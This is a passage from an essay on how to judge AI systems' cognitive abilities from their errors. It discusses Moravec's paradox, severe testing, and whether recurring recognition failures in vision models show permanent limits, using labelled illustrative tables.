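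*Anthropocentric bias* (2024) extends the complaint to language models and finds that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance unequally. They readily accept that a model might pass a test without having the ability being tested, but are less ready to accept that it might fail despite having the ability. The paper attributes this to a reasonable wish to avoid attributing human qualities to machines, but argues that a second bias won't cancel the first. It quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism".

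*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, from Mitchell's newsletter, gives a reason for some of that inequality. It points out that tests designed for people, such as medical licensing exams, rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems. A model may have memorised similar questions or found a shortcut. It is therefore sensible to doubt a machine's success more than a person's when the machine could have succeeded in one of these ways and the person couldn't.

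### Whether recognition goes with reasoning at all

Something can recognise objects well without thinking well, although the argument from mistakes uses recognition as a sign of thinking ability. In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at photographs that contained a tree. Other pigeons learned to respond to water, or to one particular person. The birds could also sort photographs they had never seen before. A pigeon might therefore do better on the boat photograph than the program that labelled it "tree", but nobody would conclude that pigeons are closer than the program to human-like cognition in general.

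People with visual agnosia can see but, because of brain damage, cannot recognise objects by sight, even though they may still know what those objects are. *To See but Not to See* (Humphreys and Riddoch, 1987) describes a man who thought a drawing of a carrot might be some kind of brush, but who could still give a good account of carrots from memory. If a computer program had made the same mistake, people might have taken it as evidence that the program didn't understand what a carrot is.

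AI systems now have an extreme version of this split. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

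In January 2026, the best model in the BabyVision study failed most of the mazes. Those results come from different models, so they don't show that Astra fails at mazes. But OpenAI's guide to its current models still warns that they can get exact counts and precise positions in pictures wrong, which a child can often get right.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for very little time. Seeing feels easy to people because the machinery for it is so old and highly developed.

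If Moravec was right, a machine that fails at something a toddler finds easy isn't necessarily worse than a toddler at everything else. The paradox also doesn't imply a permanent limit. Naming objects in photographs was hard for programs in 1988, and they have since become very good at it.

A system that can't recognise objects as people do falls short of human-like cognition by definition, but its recognition errors are poor evidence of how well it reasons about problems that don't involve images. They are better evidence of how well it reasons when the problem depends on an image, such as working out from a picture whether a boat will hit a jetty.

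### How to tell a limit from a delay

Bowers and colleagues call for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls "severe" tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) discusses a later article in which they apply this idea to the belief that networks recognise objects as people do, and argue that the evidence for it is remarkably weak.

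The claim that networks have a permanent limit needs a severe test too. A failure today doesn't provide one, because it would happen whether the limit were permanent or temporary. Three kinds of evidence test the claim more severely.

The table gives invented error rates for two skills as a model grows. Each tenfold increase in size halves the error on the first skill, but halves only the part of the error above 10% on the second.

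| Model size | Error on first skill | Error on second skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 13.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 11.9% |

The first skill shows a delay, while the second may show a limit. Nobody could tell the two apart from the first two model sizes alone, given a few points of random variation in each score. Wrong labels in the test, like those in ImageNet-A, might also explain the 10%. An error that grows with scale is more suggestive of a limit, as when larger open models gave the familiar answer about altered pictures more often than smaller ones did. Even then, different training might fix the error.

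If changing the training alone removes an error, that can disprove a permanent limit, as it did when training on repainted photographs gave ResNet-50 a shape bias. A failed attempt at retraining is much weaker evidence that a limit exists, because researchers may not have found the right pictures or the right objective. This caveat applies to the small Qwen model that practised on puzzles without getting better at following lines.

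Recognition errors are better evidence of a permanent limit if the same type of error returns on each new test. A network may learn the pictures in a test, or others very like them, without learning the skill the test was meant to measure. Only a new test of the same skill can reveal this.

### The argument from recurring errors

The third kind of evidence supports the best case for a limit. Critics of AI find a failure, developers fix it, and critics find another of the same type. Each repair should make the next test easier if networks are learning the general skill. But if they learn only cues that happen to work on the latest training pictures, the failures will keep coming back, and networks will never gain the general skill through such repairs.

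The clearest example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to do this, but Bowers and colleagues objected that the test pictures were very similar to the training pictures. Puebla and Bowers tested networks on nine sets of drawings in different styles, such as irregular shapes, lines and arrows. Networks trained on the irregular shapes failed on most of the other sets. Some networks trained on all but one set still failed on the one left out, and so did a network designed to compare objects. People can do all nine without training.

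This experiment is much stronger evidence than a collection of odd mistakes, because leaving out one set at a time tests the general skill directly. A network that had learned what "same" means should recognize identical arrows as well as it recognizes other identical shapes. The problem seems to have returned in newer systems. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did far worse than adults at finding identical figures in BabyVision.

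One reply is that failures may keep recurring because of how people choose tests. Researchers usually publish a new test because current models fail it, so new failures will appear for as long as models are imperfect. The same selection effect makes mistakes shared online poor evidence. As models improve, failures should become harder to find. If a model passes a share p of all the tests a designer might try, the designer will need 1 / (1 − p) attempts, on average, to find one it fails. That is 2 attempts if the model passes half of the tests, and 100 if it passes 99%. Papers rarely report how many test ideas researchers abandoned because the models passed.

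The reply is weaker against Puebla and Bowers than against most tests, because leaving out each set in turn gives the experimenter less freedom to pick the failures. But their networks are old and much smaller than the models of 2026.

A better reply is that errors of the same type can have different causes. The networks in the drawing experiments may never have represented sameness. A vision-language model may represent it but fail to use it, as Phi-3.5 did with crossing lines. If models fail on BabyVision's identical figures for a similar reason, their error has a different cause from the earlier networks' error and needs different training to fix. BabyVision's puzzles also require searching among many similar figures, which might explain why adults missed one in five.

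Researchers could test both replies by deciding in advance how new tests will be made and recording each model's score on its first attempt. Suppose that developers train on each test after it appears and always reach 90% on it. The scores below are invented and are for first attempts only.

| | First test | Second test | Third test | Fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill is spreading | 20% | 45% | 70% | 85% |
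| Each repair stays local | 20% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

The scores after training don't by themselves distinguish the two rows. ImageNetV2 came close to this design by testing classifiers on new photographs, and those that had improved on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. The later BabyVision scores can't serve the same purpose because the questions were already public.

Even a long run of scores like those in the second row would show only that nothing tried so far had worked. To argue convincingly for a permanent limit, someone would also have to explain what in the design causes it, as anyone can for BagNet. Bowers and colleagues start on such an explanation by suggesting that networks may need additional mechanisms to represent relations between parts. They have reason to say "may", because SigLIP solved most of the anagrams, which shows that at least one network can use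 some of these relations. Nobody has shown that SigLIP can also recognise sameness in a drawing style it has never seen.
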